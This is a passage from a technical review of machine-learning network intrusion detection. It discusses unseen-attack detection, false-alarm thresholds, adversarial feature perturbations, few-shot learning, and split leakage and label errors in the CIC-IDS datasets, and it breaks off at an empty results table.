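Zaro repeated the experiment, training on the earliest 70% of each family's traffic and testing on the rest. Another test used a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with three seeds. Neither test included FT-Transformer. Each cell in the next table gives detection under the worst perturbation, then mean detection of unseen families. The first number excludes the special search for tree models, which Zaro ran only in the main experiment.

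| Model | 2017, random split | 2017, later traffic | 2018, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 99.8% / 76.2% | 98.5% / 69.6% | 99.8% / 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% / 40.2% | 98.2% / 37.2% | 99.1% / 71.0% |
| 1D convolution | 90.9% / 25.8% | 80.3% / 18.2% | 96.3% / 28.5% |

The gap remained in every case, but its size varied widely. XGBoost caught all unseen password guessing in the 2018 data, compared with 4.2% in the 2017 data. The false-alarm rate rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6% on the later 2017 traffic because the threshold came from earlier traffic.

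Zaro tested two detectors that train only on benign traffic and so don't depend on known attacks. One was an Isolation Forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a flow from the rest. The other was an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each flow, then measures the error. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the Isolation Forest caught an average of only 10.5% of flows per family and the autoencoder only 4.6%, although their mean AUROCs were 0.878 and 0.901.

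At a 1% false-alarm rate, such a detector catches an attack only if it scores higher than 99% of benign flows, and many benign flows are odd. If every attack flow scored higher than 95% of benign flows but lower than the top 1%, the detector would catch all of them at a 5% false-alarm rate and none at 1%. XGBoost showed a similar gap on unseen port scans. Its AUROC was 0.949, but it detected only about 10% of them.

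Zaro also tested an explicit OOD method. The tree models learned each known family as a separate class, and a flow counted as detected if the model predicted an attack class, or predicted benign with a low MSP. Mean detection of unseen families fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the Random Forest and rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost. Almost all of XGBoost's gain came from the botnet family, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9%, but that family has only 221 test flows per seed.

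### Why the results disagree

The studies differ both in what they count as unseen and in how much known traffic they allow a detector to reject.

| Study | Unseen traffic | Known traffic rejected | Unseen traffic caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsini and Yang, 12 detectors | Attack types left out of training, from two networks | Up to 36% of benign flows | 93–99% |
| Matejek and colleagues | One attack from the same network | 5% of packets | 78–100% |
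| Wang and colleagues | Four other data sets | 5% of flows | 63–95% |
| Zaro, Random Forest | A whole attack family | 1% of benign flows | 76% |
| Zaro, other three classifiers | A whole attack family | 1% of benign flows | 23–40% |

Changing only the threshold can turn a poor result into a good one. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (2025), varied it for a network that separated benign traffic from malware, using a different malware-heavy data set as the unfamiliar traffic. When ODIN could reject 10% of all flows, it caught 31% of the unfamiliar ones and rejected 3% of the known ones. At 30%, it caught 66% and rejected 18%. GradBP, which scores a flow by the size of the gradient it would produce in training, matched ODIN at 10% but caught 82% at 30%. On a second task, identifying applications, ODIN did better at 30%. A ranking of detectors at one threshold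 may therefore not hold at another.

We don't know how well SAFE-NID would detect attacks if it rejected only 1% of known packets. Its AUROC of 0.990 for SSH guessing means that, on average, about 1% of known packets score as more unusual than a packet from the attack. The threshold for rejecting 1% of known packets would therefore probably fall within the range of the attack's scores, and SAFE-NID could catch well below 100% of the attack packets.

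The choice of unseen class matters at least as much. Corsini and Yang's first training set contained FTP password guessing, a denial-of-service attack and a distributed one, so many of the "unknown" attacks were variants of known ones. Zaro removed whole families of attacks, so a model tested on SSH guessing hadn't trained on FTP guessing either. In practice, some new attacks are modifications of old ones and others are not. Holding out a single tool mainly tests whether a model detects modified attacks, while holding out a family comes closer to testing whether it detects unrelated ones.

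Duplicate flows and the method of averaging can also change the headline figure. Corsini and Yang had about 159,100 port-scan flows from 2017, while Zaro had 7,695 after removing duplicates. Their counts for password guessing and botnet flows are almost the same. A detector that rejects a heavily repeated flow gets credit for every copy. Corsini and Yang's totals give each flow equal weight, so attacks with many flows affect them most, whereas Zaro's main average gives each family equal weight. Weighting Zaro's results by flow raises the Random Forest from 76.2% to 85.1% and XGBoost from 40.2% to 70.0%.

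Nearest-neighbour and density scores on a neural network's features did best in the other studies, but Zaro did not test them, so Zaro's results don't prove that they would fail under the same conditions. Zaro tested MSP on tree models, and MSP was already a poor detector in SAFE-NID's tests. A fair comparison would run the feature-based scores on whole unseen families, with duplicates removed and a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

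### Altered feature vectors and sendable traffic

Another problem with the perturbation results is that Zaro's attacker edits the feature vector that describes a flow, while a real attacker can only send packets. Monitoring software then computes the features from those packets, and many features depend on each other. For example, a flow of 10 packets in one second has a rate of 10 packets per second. If an attack doubles the recorded duration but leaves the packet count and the rate unchanged, the vector describes a flow that cannot exist.

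Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* (2022), tried to avoid such contradictions. They changed only 22 features, mostly timings, by no more than 20% each, and required the mean plus or minus the standard deviation to stay between the minimum and maximum. Their attacker didn't know the network's weights and learned only whether each flow got through. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, up to 35.7% of malicious flows evaded a neural classifier. The most efficient attack averaged about 360 attempts per success, while some others needed tens of thousands.

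Success varied greatly by attack type. Against the simplest network, most methods disguised about 99% of flows from one slow denial-of-service attack but almost none from a fast one called Hulk. However, Zhang and colleagues edited feature vectors rather than sending altered packets. Some of their 22 features describe the time between the server's replies, which an attacker can influence only indirectly.

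Espindola, Santin and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), measured how often altered flows that evade detection have inconsistent features. They attacked a neural classifier with FGSM and PGD, using the 4,788 denial-of-service flows it had detected in the UNSW-NB15 data set. They checked each altered flow against relationships that hold in real traffic. For example, two counts of the same bytes must agree, the variance must equal the square of the standard deviation, and a flow with no reply packets cannot have reply timings. The table shows the results at the largest budget, and its last column is calculated from their counts.

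| Features changed | Attack | Flows that evaded the classifier | Flows that evaded it with no contradiction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 0.1% |

Almost every successful attack that changed packet sizes or counts produced an impossible flow. Timing attacks did so less often, and only by giving reply timings to flows that had no replies. A flow that passes the checks may still be impossible to send, because the checks cover only a few relationships. Espindola and colleagues also altered packets and extracted the features again, and none of the resulting flows contained a contradiction. However, they couldn't match these flows to the originals, partly because changing the timing can change how the software groups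 packets into flows. They therefore don't report how many evaded the classifier.

Their attacks weren't designed to keep the features consistent, so the low figures in the last column don't mean that consistent evasion is rare. Zaro's results suggest that keeping the features consistent may hinder an attacker only slightly. Between 74% and 93% of Zaro's altered flows also broke at least one tested relationship, depending on the attack and the budget. Zaro then recalculated the dependent features after every step of the attack and repeated the test. Worst-case detection at ε up to 0.2 stayed at 99.8% for both tree models, rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for FT-Transformer.

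This uncertainty affects only the perturbation side of Zaro's comparison, because the unseen families consist of traffic that computers actually sent. Limiting the attacker to sendable flows within the same budget could only raise the robustness figures and widen the gap. But a real attacker has no fixed budget and may be able to wait much longer between packets. At ε = 0.5, even with the features kept consistent, the convolutional network caught only 20.7% of altered attacks.

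## What a handful of samples does to the results

The corrected CIC-IDS2017 data contain only 11 Heartbleed flows and 36 infiltration flows, too few for Zaro's tests. A researcher can have too few samples to test a detector, an operator can have too few to fit the detector or set its threshold, and a classifier can have too few to learn a new class. Each shortage distorts the results differently, and extra data for one purpose doesn't make up for a shortage in another.

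### Testing on 11 flows

A detector that catches all 11 Heartbleed flows could still have a true detection rate of about 76%, which means missing almost one flow in four. If the true rate is p and the flows are independent, the detector catches all 11 with probability p¹¹. This probability is below 5% when p is below 0.05^(1/11), or 0.76, so 76% is a one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate. A single miss would lower the bound to 64%. Catching all 36 infiltration flows would give a bound of 92%, and a bound of 99% would require 299 flows without a miss.

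A researcher can test on all 11 Heartbleed flows only if the classifier trained on none of them. If 80% of each class goes into training, two Heartbleed flows and seven infiltration flows remain for testing, and perfect scores on these give lower bounds of 22% and 65% on the detection rate. Macro-F1 makes the problem worse because it counts every class equally, however small. Missing one of the two Heartbleed flows, with no false alarms, lowers the F1 for that class from 1 to 0.67 and a 15-class macro-F1 by 0.022. This drop in macro-F1 is as large as the range across the top five models in Moczkodan and Ragab's comparison on a random split.

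Retraining the model with other random seeds shows how much the model varies, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing on the same 11 Heartbleed flows. Those flows may not be independent. If one tool produced all of them in one session, a detector will tend to catch all or none, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Setting a threshold on 100 flows

Operators usually have plenty of benign traffic, but they may have little on a new network, just after traffic changes, or when each hour of the day needs its own threshold. Suppose an operator scores 100 benign flows and flags any new flow that scores as more unusual than all of them. A new benign flow is equally likely to take any rank among the 101, so the expected false-alarm rate is 1/101, or about 1%.

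Any particular threshold may be worse than that. The true false-alarm rate exceeds r only if none of the 100 flows fell among the most unusual fraction r of benign traffic, and the probability of that is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This probability is 5% at r = 0.0295, so the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3%. With a million benign flows a day, the operator should expect 10,000 daily false alarms but can't rule out almost 30,000.

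With 1,000 benign flows and a threshold at the tenth most unusual, the expected false-alarm rate is still about 1%, but the upper bound falls to about 1.6%. Even to keep the average at ten false alarms per million flows, the operator would need 99,999 benign flows and a threshold at the most unusual one.

### More features than flows

The Mahalanobis score uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, which may not exist when samples are scarce. For example, two flows with two features each, (1, 1) and (3, 3), have a mean of (2, 2) and a sample covariance matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). Both flows lie on a diagonal line, so the estimated variance at right angles to it is zero. The score divides by that variance, so it is undefined for a flow off the line.

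A set of n samples varies in at most n − 1 directions around its mean. Zaro's flows have 82 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from 11 Heartbleed flows has no variance in at least 72 directions.

Having slightly more samples than features makes the matrix invertible but not accurate. With 100 flows and 82 features, no flow used in the estimate can have a squared distance above 98. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, new flows from the same class have an average squared distance of about 510. A threshold based on the original flows would reject nearly all new ones, so the operator has to set it on separate data.

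One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ) · Σ + λ · v · I

Here I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance of the features and λ lies between 0 and 1. In the two-flow example, v is 2. With λ = 0.1, the matrix has rows (2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2) and is invertible. Moving one unit up in both features gives a squared distance of 0.53, while moving one up in the first and one down in the second gives 10. With λ = 0.5, the two distances are 0.67 and 2. The data contain no information about spread off the line, so λ alone determines how suspicious a flow off the line looks. Researchers can choose λ on held-out data, but that takes more samples.

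The other remedy is to pool the samples of every class, each measured from its own class mean, to estimate one shared covariance matrix, as Lee and colleagues' score does. Only the mean then has to be estimated from a rare class alone, which takes far less data. With 82 features, estimating the mean from 11 flows adds only about 82/11, or 7.5, to an average squared distance of 82. But pooling assumes that every class has the same spread. In traffic data, benign flows would dominate the pooled matrix, and an attack tool that produces nearly identical flows would seem to vary as much as ordinary browsing.

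### Learning a class from a few flows

Once an analyst has confirmed a few flows from a new attack, the operator may want the classifier to recognise other flows from that attack. Learning a class from so little data is called few-shot learning, and a "shot" is usually one labelled example per class. Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, reviewed 21 studies from 2022 to 2026. Twelve studies tested five or fewer shots, and another five did not state the number. On CIC-IDS2017, the F1 scores of six studies ranged from 0.673 to 0.995. That range doesn't show which methods are better, because the studies differed in number of classes, number of shots and preprocessing.

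Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining*, combine a few attack flows with plentiful benign traffic. They train a network on triplets: an anchor flow a, another flow p of the same class and a flow n of a different class. The loss is

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is the distance between the network's outputs and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the flow from the other class is farther from the anchor than its classmate is, by at least m. New flows then get the label of their nearest neighbours. Ten attack flows form 90 ordered pairs, and combining each pair with 10,000 benign flows gives 900,000 triplets. This makes it harder for the network to memorise the training set, although all the triplets contain the same ten attack flows. Wilkie and colleagues compared their method with leading supervised and anomaly-based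 models. It was competitive at ten samples per attack class, and better in most settings from 20.

Some studies use "few-shot" much more loosely. Wang and colleagues tested their traffic classifier, NetMamba+, with 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the training data on four data sets. Most of the data sets were capped at 2,000 flows per class, with 80% used for training, so the smallest setting had up to 160 labelled flows per class. If they used their usual validation set to choose the best version of each model, they relied on as many as 200 more. Models that had first trained on unlabelled traffic generally needed fewer labels than the rest, and NetMamba+ held up best. A graph-based model called TFE-GNN matched the pre-trained models on the full data but fell sharply with fewer labels. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The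 test also doesn't show how any of the models would do with five flows.

### Finding unknown traffic with partial labels

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *M3S-UPD*, try to classify known traffic and discover unknown traffic together. The traffic comes from Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, and the classes are uses such as e-mail, video and file transfer. Their method repeats four steps:

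1. Train a classifier on the labelled flows.
2. Compute features for the unlabelled flows and group them into clusters by density.
3. Match each cluster to the nearest known class, or mark it as possibly unknown if it is too far from all of them.
4. Compare this result with the classifier's MSP. A flow joins the training data if the classifier is confident and agrees with the cluster. It counts as unknown if its cluster has no match and its MSP is among the lowest.

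Requiring both signals guards against the classifier adding flows it has confidently mislabelled to its own training data. The main tests used 30% of each known class, or roughly 150 to 1,500 flows. The table shows accuracy at different shares, counting all unknown classes as one.

| Data set | Known classes | 10% of samples | 30% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXTor | 3 of 8 | 85.3% | 94.7% | 97.2% |
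| ISCXTor | 5 of 8 | 78.6% | 84.6% | 94.4% |
| TDTor | 3 of 7 | 94.5% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| TDTor | 5 of 7 | 85.9% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

More labelled flows generally helped, especially with five known classes. On TDTor with three known classes, accuracy was 0.2 points lower at 30% than at 10%. That difference could easily be noise, but Yuan and colleagues report no repeated runs to check.

In another test by Yuan and colleagues, an expert labelled the flows that their method had flagged as unknown, and the classifier learned them as new classes. The results depended heavily on which classes were known at the start. When the initial ISCXTor classes were internet calls, peer-to-peer traffic, file transfer, video and chat, accuracy on audio traffic reached only 47%. When they started with classes that were harder to recognise, accuracy exceeded 78% on every class. An operator can't arrange to start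 with the harder classes when the new ones are attacks that nobody has seen yet.

### Attack packets as examples

Some models can use new examples without retraining, as large language models do with examples in a prompt. This is called in-context learning. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (Manzoor, Khattar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the control messages inside electricity substations. A transformer reads a window of 11 packets and classifies the newest. Each attack packet already in the window counts as one example, or "shot".

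Nobody labels these packets, so several small neural networks guess a label for each, and the transformer receives the guesses along with the packets. One version receives each guess as a single label, and another receives the full probabilities. Manzoor and colleagues trained both versions on normal traffic and five attacks, mixing these known classes to create about 700 classes in all, and tested them on four other attacks. With no shots, both versions caught at least 99% of the packets from two of these attacks. The table gives detection rates for the other two.

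| Model | Random replay of old messages | Fake "normal" messages |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 10.2% |
| LSTM | 100% | 0% |
| Vote of the small networks | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Transformer with labels, no shots | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| Transformer with labels, most shots | 80.9% | 87.9% |
| Transformer with probabilities, no shots | 87.1% | 85.8% |
| Transformer with probabilities, most shots | 95.6% | 94.9% |

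Both versions improved as attack packets accumulated, and neither flagged any normal packets. The transformer's advantage over the simple models comes entirely from the fake "normal" messages, since logistic regression caught every replayed packet without any examples. Manzoor and colleagues ran five seeds but don't give the spread for these figures. They report that results from the version with probabilities varied widely between seeds when more than 10% of its training labels were true ones instead of guesses.

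The no-shot rate matters most in a substation, where one undetected packet could cause harm. The higher rates also depend on the attacker sending packets close together. If ten normal packets separate each attack packet from the next, the window never contains an earlier attack packet.

### A few reference images under attack

None of these traffic studies tested a few-shot method against an attacker who alters inputs to evade it. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) reports such a test on photographs of manufactured products. The detector looks for defects using one to eight pictures of good products. A pre-trained image network, DINOv2, divides each picture into about 1,000 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A patch's score is its distance to the nearest reference patch, and an image's score is the average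 of its largest 1% of patch scores. The method needs no covariance matrix, and a single reference picture supplies hundreds of patches, which helps explain why it works with so little data.

The nearest neighbour can change with every small perturbation, which makes the gradient too erratic for PGD. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distances and attacked that network instead, using 20 steps at 8/255. The attack raised the scores of good areas and lowered those of defects.

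The defence uses only the reference pictures. It scores eight slightly shifted copies of each image and takes the median for each patch, because an attack designed for one grid of patches works less well on another. A second small network is trained on clean and altered reference pictures to restore the original features. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the AUROC over three seeds for three collections of product photographs.

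| Data set | Reference images | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 1 | 0.965 ± 0.005 | 0.208 ± 0.023 | 0.651 ± 0.005 |
| | 2 | 0.967 ± 0.010 | 0.239 ± 0.032 | 0.729 ± 0.011 |
| | 4 | 0.975 ± 0.001 | 0.258 ± 0.031 | 0.762 ± 0.019 |
| | 8 | 0.980 ± 0.001 | 0.235 ± 0.030 | 0.826 ± 0.012 |
| VisA | 1 | 0.857 ± 0.018 | 0.212 ± 0.017 | 0.516 ± 0.009 |
| | 2 | 0.883 ± 0.021 | 0.226 ± 0.013 | 0.574 ± 0.012 |
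| | 4 | 0.912 ± 0.009 | 0.249 ± 0.015 | 0.618 ± 0.010 |
| | 8 | 0.925 ± 0.001 | 0.244 ± 0.007 | 0.620 ± 0.020 |
| MPDD | 1 | 0.748 ± 0.015 | 0.301 ± 0.002 | 0.521 ± 0.022 |
| | 2 | 0.778 ± 0.027 | 0.326 ± 0.058 | 0.525 ± 0.059 |
| | 4 | 0.787 ± 0.022 | 0.321 ± 0.010 | 0.594 ± 0.041 |
| | 8 | 0.819 ± 0.020 | 0.341 ± 0.021 | 0.608 ± 0.044 |

Without the defence, the attack reversed the ranking, and extra reference images hardly helped. With the defence, the average AUROC rose each time more images were added, although some gains were smaller than the spread between seeds. The extra images probably help because the restoring network trains on them.

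Khan and Krawczyk also ran an adaptive attack on the four-image detector that took the shifts and the restoring network into account. It lowered the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.671 on MVTec-AD and from 0.594 to 0.554 on MPDD. On VisA it was slightly weaker than the original attack. The few-shot defence is therefore weaker than the table suggests. PatchGuard, a detector that trains adversarially on all the available normal images, gave better protection on two data sets. Its AUROCs under PGD were 0.758 on VisA and 0.706 on MPDD, but only 0.683 on MVTec-AD.

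The table's small standard deviations are for averages over many kinds of product. With one reference image, the defended AUROC under attack was 0.425 ± 0.238 for pills and 0.651 ± 0.005 for the average over all 15 products in MVTec-AD. The 0.005 may be partly luck, because the products' individual spreads would imply about 0.024 for the average if the products varied independently. These figures come from three runs, and even with normally distributed results, a standard deviation from three runs is less than half its true value about 22% of the time. More images didn't always help individual products. For pills, the mean rose to 0.694 with two images and fell to 0.584 with four.

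### Which samples, and how many

An operator with only one reference picture of a pill cannot average out the spread in the pill results. Akbari, Tahmid and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Study of Few-shot Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification*, measured the same problem in mobile network traffic. Using flows from April 2021, they trained a model to sort new flows into eight categories, such as games and e-mail, by comparing them with a few labelled flows from the network under test. They repeated each test with three random sets of labelled flows.

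With one labelled flow per category, the standard deviation of the accuracy was as high as 15 percentage points. With four, it was between 1 and 6 points. If the flows were drawn independently, quadrupling their number should roughly halve the spread, from 15 points to about 7.5, so the drop is broadly what we would expect. Accuracy depends most on which flows are chosen when there are very few of them.

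Other studies that resampled their examples partly agree. *SPRINT* (2026) presents a method for adding new classes to a classifier over time. In its tests on CIC-IDS2017, the spread narrowed for every model between five and ten shots. In *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026), however, the standard deviation of macro-F1 stayed at about one point from one shot to 50, although the researchers had expected it to shrink.

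Time also affects how many samples a model needs. Akbari and colleagues found that four to eight flows per category were enough in May and June 2021, but 16 to 32 were needed by October. An ordinary transformer trained in April was more accurate than their few-shot model in the earlier months, but with 16 flows the few-shot model was 5 points more accurate on the October traffic. On traffic from July 2019, the few-shot model was only about 40% accurate, because the features it had learned did not fit the data. *A Systematic Literature Review on Data-Efficient and Adaptive Learning Techniques* (Rahaman, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of changing traffic and reports a significant gap in the evidence on how the methods handle concept drift.

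Random resampling may also make few-shot learning look easier than it is. A random draw can include flows from any stage of an attack and any computer involved, while an operator has only the first few that someone noticed. Those probably come from one machine within a few minutes, and may resemble each other far more than they resemble the rest of the attack. A more realistic test would use the earliest flows of each attack as the labelled examples and test on the later ones.

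## How the test split changes reported accuracy

Few studies test a model on the later flows of an attack. Most assign the flows in a data set at random to training or testing. An attack tool produces long runs of almost identical flows, so a random split puts flows from the same attack in both sets. Researchers call this leakage, because the training data then contain information about the test flows that a deployed model would not have. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list it among the common causes of inflated results in intrusion detection.

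Even short runs of near-identical flows cause leakage. Suppose a tool produces flows in groups of five near-copies, and the split randomly assigns 60% of flows to training. A test flow has no near-copy in training only if the other four flows in its group are also in the test set. The probability of that is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so about 97% of test flows have a near-copy in the training set.

Removing exact duplicates solves only part of the problem, because two password guesses may differ by one byte or one millisecond. Keeping whole conversations together, as Moczkodan and Ragab did in their grouped split, does not fully solve it either, because a guessing tool can open a new conversation for each guess. In *Time-Robust Evaluation for Multi-Dataset Intrusion Detection Reveals Temporal Shortcuts and Strong Baselines*, McCleary (2026) audited samples from seven public data sets and found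 that training and test sets with no record identifiers in common still shared broader groups of traffic.

### Attacks on a timetable

The CIC data sets are especially prone to leakage because most of their attacks ran in one short session each. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, the Hulk denial-of-service attack ran from 10:43 to 11:00 on a Wednesday morning, and the distributed denial-of-service attack ran for 20 minutes on the Friday afternoon. One computer launched most of the attacks. A random split of the Hulk flows therefore puts traffic from the same 17 minutes, tool and machine in both the training and test sets.

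The successor data set has a similar timetable, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* lists in full:

| Date in 2018 | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 14 February | FTP and SSH password guessing |
| 15 February | GoldenEye and Slowloris (denial of service) |
| 16 February | SlowHTTPTest and Hulk (denial of service) |
| 20 February | LOIC over HTTP and UDP (distributed denial of service) |
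| 21 February | LOIC over UDP, HOIC (distributed denial of service) |
| 22 and 23 February | Web attacks |
| 28 February and 1 March | Infiltration |
| 2 March | Botnet |

With such a timetable, a model that receives timestamps can learn that flows to the web server at 10:50 on a certain Wednesday are attacks, without learning anything about attacks. To measure this effect, McCleary pooled the seven data sets and split them at random. Under this split, sequence models relied heavily on absolute clock time. When McCleary reset the timestamps, shifted them around the clock and masked the inputs that revealed the schedule, macro-F1 fell by 0.31 to 0.48, depending on the model, and the ranking of the models changed.

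After these changes, the best compact sequence model was Mamba, which carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next. Its macro-F1 was 0.594 ± 0.102 over three runs, while XGBoost, given summary features of the same windows, reached 0.761 ± 0.023. This agrees with the comparison on CIC-IDS2017, where a Random Forest given a single flow came close to the best sequence models. However, the ranking is different on some data sets, which the pooled averages don't show.

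### Leftover packets and empty attacks

Some of the flows and labels in the CIC data are also wrong. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced the faults in CIC-IDS2017 to the original packets. A TCP connection closes only when both sides have sent a packet with a FIN flag, but CICFlowMeter, the software that built the flows, ended each flow at the first FIN. The leftover packets, usually just two, became a separate flow with the same label as the real one. These leftover flows make up 25.9% of the data set.

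The labels were based only on addresses and time window, so any connection between attacker and victim during an attack counted as an attack. Many of these connections carried no data from the attacker. For example, infected computers tried to reach the botnet's controller, which rejected about two out of three attempts. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted" attacks. Their table lists 447,362 of them, but that is exactly how much the number of benign flows fell in an earlier step. The attack classes lost 9,103 flows in total, which is probably the correct figure.

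They trained a Random Forest on 75% of each version of the data and tested it on the rest, counting attempted attacks as benign:

| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SlowHTTPTest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
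| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 on both versions because the affected classes are small. A good score on the original data could also be misleading. The forest recognised botnet traffic partly by the packets that reset failed connections, so it had learned to detect rejected connections. It also distinguished the leftovers of different attacks by features such as header length, which depend on the attack tool rather than what the attack does.

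Relabelling cannot fix a fault in Hulk, the largest attack class in the original data, with 230,124 flows. Hulk is supposed to hold connections open until the server runs out of them, but the version in the data set sends a request to close each one, which makes the attack ineffective.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the work to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and published a rebuilt data set with corrected labelling rules. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes further flaws in the labels and the packet capture. None of these corrections removes leakage. The corrected password guesses still come from one tool in one session, and cleaner labels make them even easier to match across a random split.

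### Three splits of the same data

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint from June 2026, tests how much the split alone can change a result. It uses the official release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, without the corrections. After cleaning, which included removing duplicates, 875,951 flows remained in 15 classes. The three models were a Random Forest, LightGBM (boosted trees, like XGBoost) and a small neural network. Their settings stayed the same throughout, and each split used 60% of the flows for training:

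- The random split kept the proportions of the classes equal on both sides.
- The stratified temporal split took the earliest 60% of each class for training and the latest 40% for testing.
- The chronological split cut the whole data set at one point in time, regardless of class.

| Model | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, stratified temporal | Macro-F1, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.021 |
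| LightGBM | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.025 |
| Neural network | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.021 |

The collapse under a plain chronological split could have two causes, because the test flows are later than the training flows and also include attacks absent from training. The stratified temporal split keeps the time order but puts every class in both the training and test sets. Since macro-F1 barely changed with this split, the preprint attributes the collapse to the missing attacks and concludes that known attacks drifted little over the period.

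The conclusion about missing attacks is convincing, but the one about drift is weak because only a few attacks, such as infiltration, ran on more than one day. Hulk, for example, ran for only 34 minutes in 2018. A cut after the first 60% of its flows falls in the middle of that session, so the earliest test flows come moments after the last training flows, from the same tool and machine. The stratified split therefore has much the same leakage as the random one. Zaro's test on later traffic has the same limitation because it also split each attack family by time.

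The preprint's leakage check does not rule out leakage either. With randomly shuffled training labels, macro-F1 fell to 0.065, about what guessing among 15 classes would give. This rules out some programming errors, such as a feature that contains the label. It can't detect near-copies shared between the training and test sets, because shuffling gives the training copy a random label, so memorising it would not help a model classify the test copy.

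The preprint lists SSH password guessing among the attacks after the chronological cut, but the official timetable puts it on the first day. Either the example is a mistake or some of the timestamps were wrong. The main result would hold in either case, as long as the cut left whole attack families out of training.

### Naming an attack and noticing it

Part of the drop from 0.8 to 0.02 comes from the metric rather than from a failure to detect attacks. A classifier that never trained on HOIC can't predict that label, so its recall on HOIC is zero even if it flags every HOIC flow as some other attack. Seven attack classes in the chronological test were missing from training, and all seven had zero recall.

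Macro-F1 is not very informative here, as two hypothetical models show. Benign flows make up about 18% of the data. If the same is true of the test set, a model that labels everything benign has a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 1 on benign traffic, for an F1 of 0.31. Its F1 is zero on the other 14 classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.31/15, or 0.021. A model that flags every attack, but always under the wrong name, has an F1 of 1 on benign traffic and a macro-F1 of 1/15, or 0.067. Both scores are very low, although an operator would find the first model useless and the second excellent.

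The Random Forest's macro-F1 was 0.021, the same as that of the model that labels everything benign. Its weighted F1, which counts each class by its number of flows, was 0.051, close to the 0.057 that model would have and well below the other imaginary model's 0.18. The forest therefore must have labelled most of the unseen attacks benign. It also wrongly flagged only 0.11% of benign flows. These two facts are more informative than the collapse in macro-F1, because an operator who saw so few false alarms might think the system was working while most of the unseen attacks were getting through.

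The chronological split is also a harsh test, which the preprint describes as a deliberate worst case. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which attacks are new depends on the organisers' timetable, whereas a real network would see some new attacks and many familiar ones. The score therefore measures how a model handles attacks it has never seen, and can't be used to estimate how often it would fail in deployment. Zaro's tests on held-out families measure the same thing more precisely, because they give detection for each family at a fixed false-alarm rate.

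### Confidence can recover when detection does not

In the preprint's other experiment, the researcher trained a Random Forest on the benign and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) flows of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested it on one January day and one March day from a different data set, CIC-DDoS2019. The data sets share 45 features, but matching them by name finds only 24 because the same software labelled its columns differently in the two releases.

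About 97% of the flows in CIC-DDoS2019 are attacks, so accuracy would be misleading. The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

where TP and TN are the numbers of correctly labelled attack and benign flows, FP is the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed attacks. A perfect model has an MCC of 1, a model that guesses has 0, and one that is always wrong has −1.

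A separate metric, expected calibration error (ECE), measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90% sure of each of 100 labels, about 90 should be correct. If only 60 are, the gap for that group is 0.30.

Without adjustment, the forest labelled almost everything benign with high confidence. The researcher then recalibrated it using the correct labels for the earliest 1%, 5% or 10% of each capture, and tested it on the remaining flows. The recalibration method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that turns the forest's scores into new probabilities without changing the forest.

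| Capture | Share used to recalibrate | ECE | MCC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
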